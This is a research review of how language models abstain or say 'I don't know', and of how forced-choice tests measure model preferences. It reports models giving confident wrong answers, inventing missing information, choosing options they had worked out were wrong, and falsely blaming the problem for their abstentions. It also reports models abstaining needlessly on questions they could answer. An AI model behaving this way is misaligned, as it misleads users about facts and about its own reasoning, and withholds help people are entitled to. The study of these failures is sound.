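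*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up paper in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

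In another test, Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. But its average score, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The mathematics here is hard to dispute. The claim about how models turn out is less certain, because it depends on how much developers care about accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, so it must also consider things other than those scores.

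Kalai and colleagues also explain why models give wrong answers. A model trained to predict text learns that a birthday is a date, but it cannot work out a particular person's birthday from a general pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that a well-calibrated model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of people saying they don't know.

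### How models learn to say it

Developers therefore have to teach abstention in post-training. R-Tuning, an early method from 2024, fine-tuned models on "I don't know" answers, much as Yang and colleagues did. Researchers first tested the model to decide which questions to label that way, so the labels fit only that version and go out of date as the model learns more.

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and receives a reward for each. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Junwei Zhang, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one such method, TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the quiz rules with *c* = 1, so a model that maximized the reward would answer whenever its credence was above 0.5.

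It is less clear what such a model learns. Junwei Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a simpler method, in which the original model always answers and a separate program withholds the answers that seem least reliable. They set the program to withhold as many answers as TruthRL did, across three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model had gotten 84.3 percent of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. When the program judged reliability by how much a model's repeated answers differed in meaning, 84.6 percent of the answers it withheld were wrong. When it used a cruder measure, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, 59.5 percent were wrong.

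TruthRL's abstentions were therefore about as well aimed as those of a good outside filter, which would be surprising if it had only learned to decline certain topics. But a contestant who understood the quiz rules would answer fewer questions as the reward for abstaining went up, and when the researchers retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered hardly changed. Other groups have also found that models trained this way tend to settle into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates. *TIAR* and a method called UCPO are meant to prevent this by adjusting how strongly training favors abstention as it proceeds, though one analysis suggests that such fixes can't fully solve the problem.

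A small part of the training data can also change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples that seemed to have the most influence on abstention in four small models. One was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The retrained models declined more questions with no known answer when the responses in these examples were rewritten as abstentions, and fewer when they were rewritten as direct answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much weaker effect. The edits did not damage the models' general abilities, so two models with similar knowledge can say "I don't know" at quite different rates.

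### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

If models apply something like the threshold rule, telling them the penalty should change how often they answer. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by adding the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question. They stated the rule as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty. All four models abstained more as the equivalent penalty rose, but they were still far too confident. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, each model scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

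Moon (2026) tested smaller models in more detail in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. The main set was 12 saved versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken at different stages of post-training. Moon asked them trivia questions and told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold. In half of the conditions, Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain."

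At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which is like raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. A different sentence that simply permitted abstention, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55 percent.

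The models were already abstaining on 93 percent of questions at the lowest threshold, so their rates had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on between 38 and 66 percent of questions, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Another possibility is that the models had so little information that they were right to abstain at every threshold. To check this, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability it gave to "yes," adjusted against answers already marked right or wrong. A simple program that applied the 0.5 threshold to the adjusted probabilities answered 46 percent of the questions and got 71 percent of those right. With the extra line, the models answered only 7 percent. They had usable information about which answers were likely to be right but made little use of it when deciding whether to abstain.

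Moon then told the models how likely their answers were to be correct, so they did not have to estimate it. Each prompt showed a model its earlier answer and this probability, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 0.8, a model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The average was 0.18 when the prompt posed only the abstract choice, without the question and answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with a stated probability but hardly adjusted their abstentions to the threshold when they had to judge their own answers.

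Training helped only in part. Moon fine-tuned one model, OLMo 3 7B, on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64 percent at 0.3 to 27 percent at 0.5 and 5 percent at 0.75. But when asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered 93 percent of the questions at 0.75. A contestant who had been declining because of the penalty would have no reason to start guessing when asked to be brief.

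These results cover open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the stakes. Even so, a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing the consequences of errors.

### Not knowing the answer and not having a question

The threshold rule assumes that the question has an answer. A model that abstained only because of low confidence would treat the false-premise question about Jefferson's Ferrari like an obscure trivia question.

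Benedikt Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether models' confidence separates the two cases. Five models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, each answered up to 300 questions, half of which had no answer. Wagner measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the words of its reply. The score was the chance that this measure would rank a random pair of questions correctly, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable questions from unanswerable ones with scores of only 0.54 to 0.67.

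Predictions of answerability based on the models' internal activity did far better, scoring 0.97 to 0.99, but most of that came from the choice of questions. A program that saw only which words a question contained scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were often philosophical, unlike the answerable ones. Benedikt Wagner therefore turned to real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. On these questions, the word-based program's score fell to 0.59, the internal signal's to around 0.7, and confidence's to between 0.50 and 0.58. The models were about as fluent when the assumption was false as when it was true.

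Asking the models directly whether a premise was sound helped a little, with scores of up to 0.67, though one model did worse than chance. Telling a model to check premises before answering made it challenge both sound and false ones. So if one of these models answers the Ferrari question, we shouldn't infer that it has a settled belief about the color. If it declines, low confidence alone would not show that it had noticed the problem.

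*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of defective questions, drawn from 20 datasets covering false premises, missing information, unclear requests, outdated facts, matters of opinion and questions nobody can answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. Asking for the weight would count as an abstention, as would saying "I don't know" or pointing out a false premise, so the benchmark groups several kinds of response together.

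The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, varied widely in how often they abstained. Some abstained on nearly all of one set of unanswerable questions but on almost none of a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as those with 8 billion. Models trained to reason step by step abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing numbers when key information was deleted from a math problem.

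Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems and other tasks a computer can check. Rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to identify problems that can't be solved. This result is better evidence for the argument about scoring than the survey of benchmarks is.

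However, the reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. A definite answer is therefore weak evidence that the model treated the question as settled.

Later work suggests that the loss is reversible. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports this improvement on grade-school math problems with and without the information needed to solve them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when a prompt described when to abstain, without declining many more answerable questions.

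A model can abstain often without being good at telling when to abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, abstention rates ranged from 0 to 63 percent across models. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the difference between models came from a general tendency to abstain that had little to do with whether a correct answer was available.

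### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

The best sign that a model's abstentions reflect its own knowledge would be that the model gets those questions wrong when it tries to answer them. Kalai and colleagues' data allow a rough check for GPT-5-mini. When they told it always to guess, its abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent, its right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, and its errors rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. If its answers to the other questions stayed about the same, it got only around 9 percent of the newly answered questions right, against 43 percent of those it had chosen to answer, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong.

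GPT-4o's abstentions were much less informative. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and then could abstain on them. GPT-4o abstained on 85 percent of the SimpleQA questions it had gotten wrong, but also on 65 percent of those it had gotten right. Knowing that it abstained therefore raises the chance that its answer was wrong from 36 percent to only 43 percent.

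Even a model that abstains on the right questions might not be using self-knowledge. A quiz contestant could decline every question about minor 19th-century politicians because most people get those wrong, without considering what they remember. Moon tested for this by comparing the fine-tuned OLMo model with a policy based on how often other models got each question right. The OLMo model was no better at choosing which questions to answer than this policy, or than a version trained on a record of what another model knew. Moon concluded that the OLMo model had learned which questions are hard in general. In a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own record worked slightly better than training on another model's.

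People also judge their knowledge partly by how obscure a question seems, so a model that relies on difficulty could still be suspending judgment. But on Guilielmo's account, suspended judgment has to result from a completed examination of the question, and noticing that a question is of a difficult type seems to fall short of that. GPT-5-mini's behavior is compatible with such an examination, but its abstentions could also come from a good sense of difficulty.

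Moon's experiment produced a pattern that looks like imprecise credence. In the condition without the extra line, one version of a model made inconsistent decisions on 40 percent of the questions, declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. An agent that followed the rule could do this if its credence were imprecise and both thresholds lay inside its range, but not if its credence were fixed and precise.

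But the models also handled the threshold badly when the prompt supplied a precise probability, and imprecision in their own credences can't explain that. Some models gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated number, so imprecision could still have affected their results. The OLMo 3 versions relied almost entirely on the stated number, yet when the threshold rose by 0.4, the probability at which they switched to answering rose by at most about 0.3. Imprecise credence also fits poorly with the effect of asking for a short reply. If answering and abstaining were both open to the fine-tuned model on every question the request affected, its credence would have had to include values above and below 0.75 on nearly nine in ten questions, most of which it gets wrong.

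A simpler explanation of these results is that models have precise credences that shift with the wording of the prompt, and that they understand the scoring rule poorly. Imprecise credence remains possible, and changing the default, as the quizmaster does, would be a better test for it. A model might withdraw an answer only at a higher penalty than the one at which it stops volunteering it. A researcher would still need to rule out a simple tendency to keep the default, for instance by running the same test with a stated probability of 70 percent.

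## When an "Unknown" option is added to questions the model can answer

Moon's small models abstained far more often when the prompt listed "I abstain" as one of two permitted replies. Offering the option might therefore cause a model to abstain even on questions it could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens and call it "abstention inflation."

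Ling and colleagues tested this with logic problems in which a model reads some facts and judges whether a claim is true or false. Suppose every nurse at a clinic knows first aid, and Ana is a nurse there. The claim that Ana knows first aid is true, and the claim that she doesn't is false. The claim that she can drive is undetermined, because the facts neither prove nor disprove it. The researchers took 500 problems from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that need up to 20 steps of deduction, and 500 from FOLIO, a set of problems that people wrote in ordinary language. In each sample, half of the claims were true, half were false, and none were undetermined.

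The October 2026 version of the study covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the only options were "True" and "False," the models got 79 percent of the problems right on average. When the prompt also offered "Unknown," they chose it 34.5 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The rate of "Unknown" answers ranged from 15 percent for Gemini on FOLIO to 69 percent for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. These rates may not hold for the public versions of the models, because the study used versions hosted by a partner company, and those performed very differently from the public ones.

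Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The drop wasn't small just because the questions were easy. GPT-5.4-nano got just 51 percent of the four-option logic questions right, yet chose "Unknown" on under 6 percent of them. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure should have abstained on many more.

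### A random word in place of "Unknown"

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean." The models chose the random word at rates within 6.2 points of those for "Unknown." One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option causes the abstentions regardless of its wording, and that models may have learned in training to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

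But the prompt still asked whether each claim was "true, false, or undetermined," and the labels were "True," "False" and "Cerulean." Using "Cerulean" to mean "undetermined" is sensible, and a person filling in a form with a misprinted third box would probably do the same. The experiment shows that models can work out what a label is for. To show that a meaningless option causes abstention, the prompt would have to ask only whether each claim is true or false and still list "Cerulean."

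The wording of the instruction could also explain why the four-option questions were barely affected. The instruction for those questions was to select one of the given options, with no mention that the answer might be undetermined. Some models do abstain often on four-option questions, as ChatGPT Astra did in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, even when the right answer was listed.

The wording of the option affects how often some models abstain. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models that answer questions about images. When the images had thick fog, one model abstained on 85 percent of questions if the option was worded to say that the image was too unclear to decide, but on 53 percent if it read "I don't know." The wording made no difference for two other models.

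### Whether the models knew the answers

On true-false questions, a model with no idea of the answer guesses correctly half the time, so it loses about five right answers for every ten guesses it replaces with "Unknown." Ling and colleagues are therefore wrong to assume here that adding the option would not change accuracy much if models abstained only from real uncertainty. The models in their study lost 5.7 right answers for every ten abstentions, which is not much more than five. The models' wrong answers also fell, from about 21 percent of all problems to 6 percent. If 2 points had been deducted for each wrong answer, they would have scored better with the option than without it, so abstaining could have been the right choice under the threshold rule in many of these cases.

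A follow-up experiment provides better evidence that the models knew some of the answers. Ling and colleagues retested each model on the problems where it had chosen "Unknown," this time making it pick "True" or "False." The models got 66 percent right. If they knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, they knew about 32 percent, since 32 plus half of the remaining 68 is 66. Ling and colleagues call this a lower bound on the share of abstentions that were artifacts. But a model with a credence of 0.66 in its best answer to every problem would also get 66 percent right, without knowing any of the answers. When "Unknown" was available, the models were right on about 91 percent of the problems they chose to answer, so they had mostly abstained on problems that were harder for them.

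The follow-up prompt also gave the models new information by stating that the problem could be reasoned out and, with "Unknown" removed, implying that the facts settled the claim. Suppose a model looks for a proof that Ana knows first aid and doesn't find one. This is some evidence for "False" if the only possibilities are true and false, but if the claim may also be undetermined, that would explain the missing proof too. A model can therefore do better than chance in the follow-up even if it had no settled answer before.

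Ling and colleagues consider GPT-5.4-nano on FLD the clearest case against real uncertainty, since the model abstained on more problems than it had gotten right without the "Unknown" option. But when it had to choose, it got only 52.5 percent of those problems right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It seems more likely that the model couldn't solve the problems and chose "Unknown" for that reason.

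Two other results are consistent with real uncertainty. Abstention rose with the number of deduction steps, and when Ling and colleagues added 600 problems that really were undetermined, the models chose "Unknown" on 85 percent of them. But abstention sometimes exceeded 20 percent even on problems that took one to three steps. On 66 percent of the problems they had abstained on, the models chose "Unknown" again in all three further attempts. This rules out chance, but a problem that is too hard for a model on one attempt will usually be too hard on the next.

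### What the models wrote about their abstentions

In a logic problem, "Unknown" can be a definite judgment that the facts leave the claim open. A model that reaches this judgment has answered the question, even if it is wrong. A model that can't work out whether the facts settle the claim is closer to suspended judgment, but it would choose the same option.

Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had answered "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult and they had given up, or because there was not enough information for any answer. Across models and problem sets, the models chose insufficient information in 94.6 to 100 percent of replies. This was false every time, because the given facts determined whether each claim was true or false.

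However, the models had just answered "Unknown" to a prompt in which that meant "undetermined," so it was consistent for them to say the problem was at fault. They may have been repeating a mistaken conclusion rather than denying an ability they had. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar tendency in a different task, where models had to choose a reason for their uncertainty. They tended to choose ambiguity or missing documents and seldom chose their own limited ability. A model's explanation of why it abstained is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

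The reasoning that the models wrote before answering is not much clearer. Ling and colleagues used a smaller language model to judge which answer each piece of reasoning supported. When the models answered "Unknown," their reasoning supported the right answer in 40.6 percent of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4 percent. These figures are so close that the reasoning could have favored either answer at random, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The first figure therefore does not show that the models often reached the right answer and then withheld it.

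One of Ling and colleagues' worked examples shows how hard such reasoning is to classify. The facts imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone." The claim is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which is false if "either … or" rules out being both and undetermined otherwise. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be human without being a phone, and answered "Uncertain." Ling and colleagues interpret this reasoning as having reached "False," but it shows only that the claim need not be true, which is also the case for an undetermined claim.

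Their other example is better evidence of an artifact. When GPT-5.4-nano had to choose between true and false, it found a complete proof that a character called Kendra is presidential. When it could also answer "Unknown," it identified a necessary link that was not among the stated facts and stopped without trying to derive it. The option seems to have ended the search early, as "don't know" does for Krosnick's tired survey respondents. But the model never reached the right answer, so it was not withholding an answer it had found.

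### The effects of training and size

Ling and colleagues argue that models work out the right answer, then override it with "Unknown" in their last layers. They examined three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using a method that translates a model's intermediate states into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. Adding an "Unknown" option made "Unknown" much more likely in the last eight of 33 layers. The increase was largest in the version trained on example replies, smaller in the version with no post-training, and close to zero in a version trained only by reinforcement learning.

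This is some evidence that supervised fine-tuning makes models more likely to use the "Unknown" option. It is weak evidence of an override, since any model that follows instructions should give a word a higher probability once the prompt lists it as an answer. The method also did not include a check for "True" or "False" in the middle layers, so it can't show that a right answer was there to be overridden.

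Comparisons within Google's Gemma family also suggest that instruction tuning contributes to the effect. At the two smaller sizes, the instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than the base models, which had no post-training, but at the two larger sizes the difference nearly disappeared. Ling and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes the effect and that size reduces it. But abstention rose with size among the base models, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause.

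They attribute this to training in which "Unknown" earns the same reward whether a question has no answer or is merely too hard for the model. A model could learn from this that "Unknown" is an acceptable reply whenever reasoning gets difficult.

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that training can produce such a habit. Rath fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on ordinary instructions mixed with multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "unknown," which made up 7 percent of the data. The model still got 75 percent of a set of four-option science questions right. When Rath added the option "Cannot be determined," the model chose it on 95 percent of the same questions, and its accuracy fell to 4 percent. A version fine-tuned without the "unknown" examples was about as accurate on the original questions but chose the added option only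 3 percent of the time. The two models seem to have known about the same amount of science, so uncertainty can't explain the difference.

### Measuring confidence before offering the option

Ling and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence before adding the "Unknown" option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took this kind of measurement in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using four models and 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first recorded each model's confidence in its chosen answer, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as that of alternative predictors such as the question's topic.

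They also changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it toward a pattern associated with high confidence reduced abstention, and pushing it the other way increased abstention. This doesn't settle whether confidence affects abstention, because adding the pattern may have discouraged abstention directly rather than by raising confidence. They found the pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining with questions on which it favored one only slightly.

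These results are compatible with the prompt itself causing some of the abstentions. A prompt can make a model more likely to abstain overall, while the model's confidence determines which questions it abstains on. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 percent of the questions despite this warning. How a model's abstentions vary across questions under one prompt is therefore more informative than its overall abstention rate.

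### Choosing an answer when none is right

Post-training can also make models abstain too little. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums with two answer options, both wrong, and told them to "respond solely with A or B." A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum. GPT-4o solved every sum when the right answer was listed but never objected when it was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected either, but it objected 99 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned that the right answer might not be listed.

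The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99 percent of the time, and the post-trained version 16 percent. Part of this gap may reflect instruction-following rather than judgment, because a base model that ignores the instruction to reply only with A or B and writes out the sum also passes. In one follow-up, dropping that instruction raised the pass rate from 9 to 84 percent. Further training can also raise the pass rate. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92 percent to 12 after instruction tuning, then rose to 100 after reinforcement learning.

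Models sometimes chose a wrong option even after finding the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku worked out that 59 + 63 is 122, then chose 123. People make similar choices. Of 50 people who took a 30-question version of the test, 14 missed all three questions with no right answer, though the study's other figures for this group are not quite consistent.

These models date from 2024, but newer ones still make the mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from mathematics questions, told models to abstain if no option was valid, and set a penalty for choosing a wrong one. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 12 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 21 percent. The rates were nearly as high on questions the models had consistently answered correctly before. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points made little difference. Stating that there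 might be no valid option helped more. It cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate from about 31 to 9 percent on questions the model had consistently solved.

Both kinds of error may occur because instruction tuning teaches models to reply with one of the listed options. If the list is "A" and "B," they choose one even when both are wrong, and if it includes "Unknown," they treat that as a normal answer. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. When the instructions allowed Qwen3-8B to answer "none" but the options didn't list it, the model answered nearly all of the questions whose correct option was missing. When "none" was listed, it answered only 46 percent of them, but it also wrongly declined 19 percent of the questions that had a correct option, up from zero. The comparison is imperfect because the version without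 a listed "none" also mixed together the options from several questions.

A better test would replace "Unknown" in the logic problems with two options, "the facts don't settle this" and "I can't work it out." If a model chose the first on the problem about Ana's first-aid training, it would be mistaken about the facts. If it chose the second, a researcher could compare that choice with the model's confidence before either option was added. If it chose whichever option was offered, even on problems it otherwise always solved, it would be showing the habit that Rath's training produced.

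## Choosing between outcomes and values when a neutral answer is allowed

Unlike logic problems and trivia, a choice between a car and a sum of money, or between privacy and protection, has no right answer to check a model's reply against. Researchers have to infer from the choices themselves whether a model has a preference, is indifferent or has no settled view, and most have used forced choice.

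### Fitting one ranking to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot," and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B." In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again.

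They fitted a random utility model to the answers. The model treats an outcome's value as a number that varies around an average from one answer to the next, and assumes the chooser picks the outcome with the higher value at that moment. If outcomes *x* and *y* have averages μₓ and μᵧ and variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the probability of choosing *x* is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if a car has an average of 1 and a parrot has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the car 84 percent of the time.

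The formula fit larger models better. The largest models also had very few preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

However, the formula cannot represent incomparability. If a model chooses each of two outcomes half the time, the fit gives them equal averages, whatever the reason for the split. Preferences can also be complete without being decisive, although Mazeika and colleagues took growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences were becoming complete. Their definition allows ties, so a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences.

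A model that picks an option could still have incomplete preferences, because it may pick arbitrarily when forced to choose. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that a chooser who found the options hard to compare may have formed a preference only by thinking about the choice.

Models can be decisive even where a settled preference seems unlikely. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied choices with no clear winner, like those a user faces when naming a child. Models had strong and repeatable preferences, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically. A ranking that stays stable when the question is reworded is therefore better evidence of a preference than decisiveness on one pair. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this stability and found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities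 stayed much the same across languages, typos and option labels.

### A car or $3,000

On some pairs of outcomes, a model gives the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Where they had no firm preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B." In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when the prompt gives them no other way to do so. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

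The better predictions show that a constant "A" doesn't reflect a strong preference for the outcome listed first, but not that the model values the two outcomes equally. Averaging would also improve the predictions if the model found the outcomes incomparable and defaulted to "A," or if it slightly preferred one but had a stronger habit of answering "A."

The researchers' main example is close to a sweetening test. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car.

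But a sweetening test needs a small improvement, and this one more than tripled the money. If GPT-4o was exactly indifferent at $3,000, an extra $100 should have made it choose the money. If instead it had no single value for the car, and every value from $2,000 to $6,000 was permissible, it would have kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $2,900.

| Sum offered against the car | If indifferent at $3,000 | If incomparable from $2,000 to $6,000 | What GPT-4o chose |
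|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car | car |
| $2,900 | car | "A" in both orders | not tested |
| $3,000 | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders |
| $3,100 | money | "A" in both orders | not tested |
| $10,000 | money | money | money |

GPT-4o's three results fit both explanations. They show that its choices depended on the amount of money, and that any range of incomparability lay between $1,000 and $10,000.

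A model that answers "A" in both orders at $3,100 may still have a complete ranking. Suppose it values the car at exactly $3,500, but its habit of answering "A" outweighs any difference smaller than $1,000. It would then answer "A" in both orders at any amount between $2,500 and $4,500. Researchers could measure this habit with options that are easy to compare, such as $3,000 in cash and a check for $3,100.

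Some evidence suggests that the habit of answering by position is weak in such cases. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models favored one position only when the two portfolios were identical. If GPT-4o likewise answered by position only when two sums of money were nearly equal, but did so across a range of thousands of dollars when comparing money with the car, incomparability would be the better explanation. The prompt would also have to describe the car, since the model might otherwise assume a wreck in one answer and a new car in the next.

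*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) counted picks that depend on the order of the options as violations of completeness, along with explicit answers of "incomparable." Under Mazeika and colleagues' reading, order-dependent picks are compatible with completeness. Neither classification has much support without a test in small steps.

### Improving one option in steps

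No study appears to have offered a model both a mildly improved option and a neutral answer. The closest is *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), which took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a model write three better and three worse versions of each. One of these "ladders" concerns a person's happiness over ten minutes, from a faint flicker of contentment to more intense happiness than the person has ever felt. The study then paired every version with 30 fixed alternatives and presented each pair as a forced choice 20 times, 10 in each order.

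A better version should win at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, the win rate rose or held steady over all seven steps for only 59.5 percent of comparisons on average. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for a version of GLM-4.5 with no post-training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models ranked the versions directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 percent of the time.

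The MINT lab's online summary, *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 could choose between saving one alligator from death and giving a person happiness, with only the level of happiness varying. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness when it increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it increased from the best of the person's life so far to even greater happiness.

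Ajayi and colleagues interpret such dips as incoherent preferences. If the model prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to ordinary happiness, its preferences form a cycle. But a model forced to choose may pick the alligator without preferring it. It could rank ordinary happiness above mild happiness, find neither comparable with an alligator's life, and pick arbitrarily whenever the alligator is an option. Dips were most common on ladders about personal freedom and religion, where one might expect incomparability, and least common on those about lives and species. However, Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, which would produce the same pattern.

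A win rate that stays near one half while the option improves would be a more specific sign of incomparability. The study's main score isn't designed to detect this. A model that always answered "A" would choose each version in exactly half of the trials, and it would count as perfectly coherent because its win rate would never fall.

Claude Opus 4.6's average win rate was notably flat across the seven steps, although the model ranked the versions correctly at least 98 percent of the time. The flatness more likely comes from pairs that the model settled the same way at every step than from incomparability, because win rates on individual pairs were mostly near 0 or 1. For example, someone who would choose saving a life over ten minutes of mild happiness would usually also choose it over ten minutes of bliss. The existing data could still be checked for incomparability by counting the pairs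 on which a model chose an option by its position at several steps in a row.

### Several rankings in one model

Resistance to sweetening could also come from a model having several rankings rather than one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a single ranking with random noise could almost never produce the forced choices of seven open models. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better.

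Suppose a model values the car at $2,000 in half of its answers and at $6,000 in the other half. It will choose $3,000 over the car half the time, and raising the offer to $3,100 won't change that, even though each choice comes from a complete ranking. This resembles Levi's picture of several permissible values, but the two should produce different answers when the prompt allows a neutral one. A model that holds both valuations at once has a reason to answer "I can't compare these," but a model that uses one complete ranking at a time doesn't.

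The extra rankings may not all be values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for the moral dilemmas, but it also needed about four to compare the half-lives of isotopes, where only one order is correct. On that task, the rankings are more likely to be rules of thumb.

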